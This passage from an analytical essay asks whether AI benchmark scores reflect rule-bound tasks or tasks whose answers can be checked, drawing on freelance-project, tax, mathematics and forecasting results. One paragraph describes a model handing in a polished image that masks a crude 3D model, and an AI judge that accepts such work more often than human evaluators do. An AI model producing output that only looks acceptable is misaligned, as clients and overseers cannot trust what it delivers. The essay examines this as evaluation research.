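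The deadline follows from the same rule by simple arithmetic, but the agent failed to consider that a client might need to know it. The agent would have earned full marks if the answer key had covered only Anna's question. Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits from finding such gaps, built 50 of these tax cases with incomplete instructions and conflicting records.

### Freelance work that a client would accept

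*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on work with far fewer rules, including animation, architecture, product design and audio. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, which took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. This standard is stricter than earning most of the points on a checklist, although the client is hypothetical.

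GPT-5 met that standard on 1.7% of projects, although its win rate on GDPval was 39.0%. The reasons for failure suggest that the gap exists because agents could not yet operate design software well or finish long projects, which has little to do with knowing when to depart from a rule. Evaluators most often cited amateurish quality (45.6% of failures) or incomplete work (35.7%), and another 17.6% involved technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. The inflation argument would also predict this gap, since GDPval includes many rule-bound office jobs and the freelance projects include almost none, but weak software skills and unfinished work are a simpler explanation.

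The latest results also point that way. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model in November 2026, about twice the rates of Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). The projects did not become more codified over that period. Part of the rise came from better tools and larger budgets. The original limit was $30 per project, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving the earlier Fable 5 a $150 limit and adding a second agent that criticises the work until it meets that agent's standard.

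Absolute scores are a poor guide to which kinds of work suit AI, because test makers choose how hard the tasks are. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scores 12% on their benchmark, which combines law and finance with fields such as chip design and software engineering. They left out government and insurance, two of the most rule-bound sectors, because they expect most early AI revenue to come from other sectors.

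### A proof and a forecasting contest

AI has had major successes where no protocol gives the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. No textbook contained a method for proving the hypothesis, but the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

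Forecasting has no rulebook either. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Entrants estimate the probability of future events, so they have to weigh incomplete evidence, much as candidates do in script concordance tests. But events decide the score, so a forecaster who disagrees with the experts and turns out to be right gets full credit. However, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, so AI's lead over the best people is not secure.

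These successes suggest a rival explanation, that AI does best where someone can check the answer, whether or not a rule prescribes it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that when a program can check the answers, a developer can train a model by letting it attempt millions of problems and rewarding the successful attempts, which is hard to do for tasks like advising a worried client.

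The freelance projects show that some work is hard to check. In one, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A reviewer would have to open the 3D model in design software to catch this. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.25%. A developer who trained an AI model on that judge's verdicts would partly be rewarding work that only looks acceptable.

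### Codified work and checkable work

A clear rule usually makes an answer easy to check, so rules and checks are often confused. Separating them requires examples of work that has one without the other.

| | Easy to check | Requires expert judgment to check |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule applies | Multiple-choice questions on guidelines: 97.5% to 99.7% | Law and finance tasks in PRBench: about 60% |
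| No rule gives the answer | Research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4: 98% | Epoch AI's own work: 65%; freelance projects: 41.3% |

The mathematics score is GPT-6 Astra's, as reported by OpenAI. By contrast, the same model averaged 65%, level with Claude Fable 5.1, when Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded it on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. No protocol prescribes the answer to a research-level mathematics problem or the content of a research plan, but only the mathematics answer is easy to verify. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that those newer models did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee either.

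In the table, scores differ more between the columns than between the rows, which favours the rival account. But the table contains only a handful of results on incompatible scales, and other choices would weaken the pattern. Even the best model failed most of the time on Zhang and colleagues' cancer guideline items, which a program graded, so having answers that a program can check evidently isn't enough for a high score. Perhaps developers had not trained models on such items, or the program rejected too many reasonable answers.

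The diagnostic studies fit the competing explanation better, because AI's lead over doctors was largest on rare diseases. No single protocol covers these diseases, but lab tests can often confirm them.

If scores are inflated because tests use tasks whose answers can be checked, grading medical AI against confirmed diagnoses instead of guidelines would not fully remove the inflation. The test would still include only cases with a definite answer, and doctors also handle cases without one, such as deciding whether a frail patient would want another operation.

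A reliable check also lets people discard failures. If a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), and the proof checker will identify it. A model that chose the right treatment 1% of the time would be useless, because a patient can't try 500 treatments. The Riemann proof therefore shows how much a model can achieve when mistakes do little harm, not that it is reliable on every case. The forecasting results are better evidence of reliability, since entrants can't withdraw their bad predictions.

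Researchers could test the two accounts against each other with GDPval's 220 public tasks. Professionals would rate how far a written rule determines the right answer to each task. Patwardhan and colleagues already have a rough measure of checkability, because their software recorded how long experts took to assess each deliverable, 109 minutes on average. Researchers could then compare tasks of similar length and file type to see whether models win more often where a rule determines the answer or where an expert can check it quickly.
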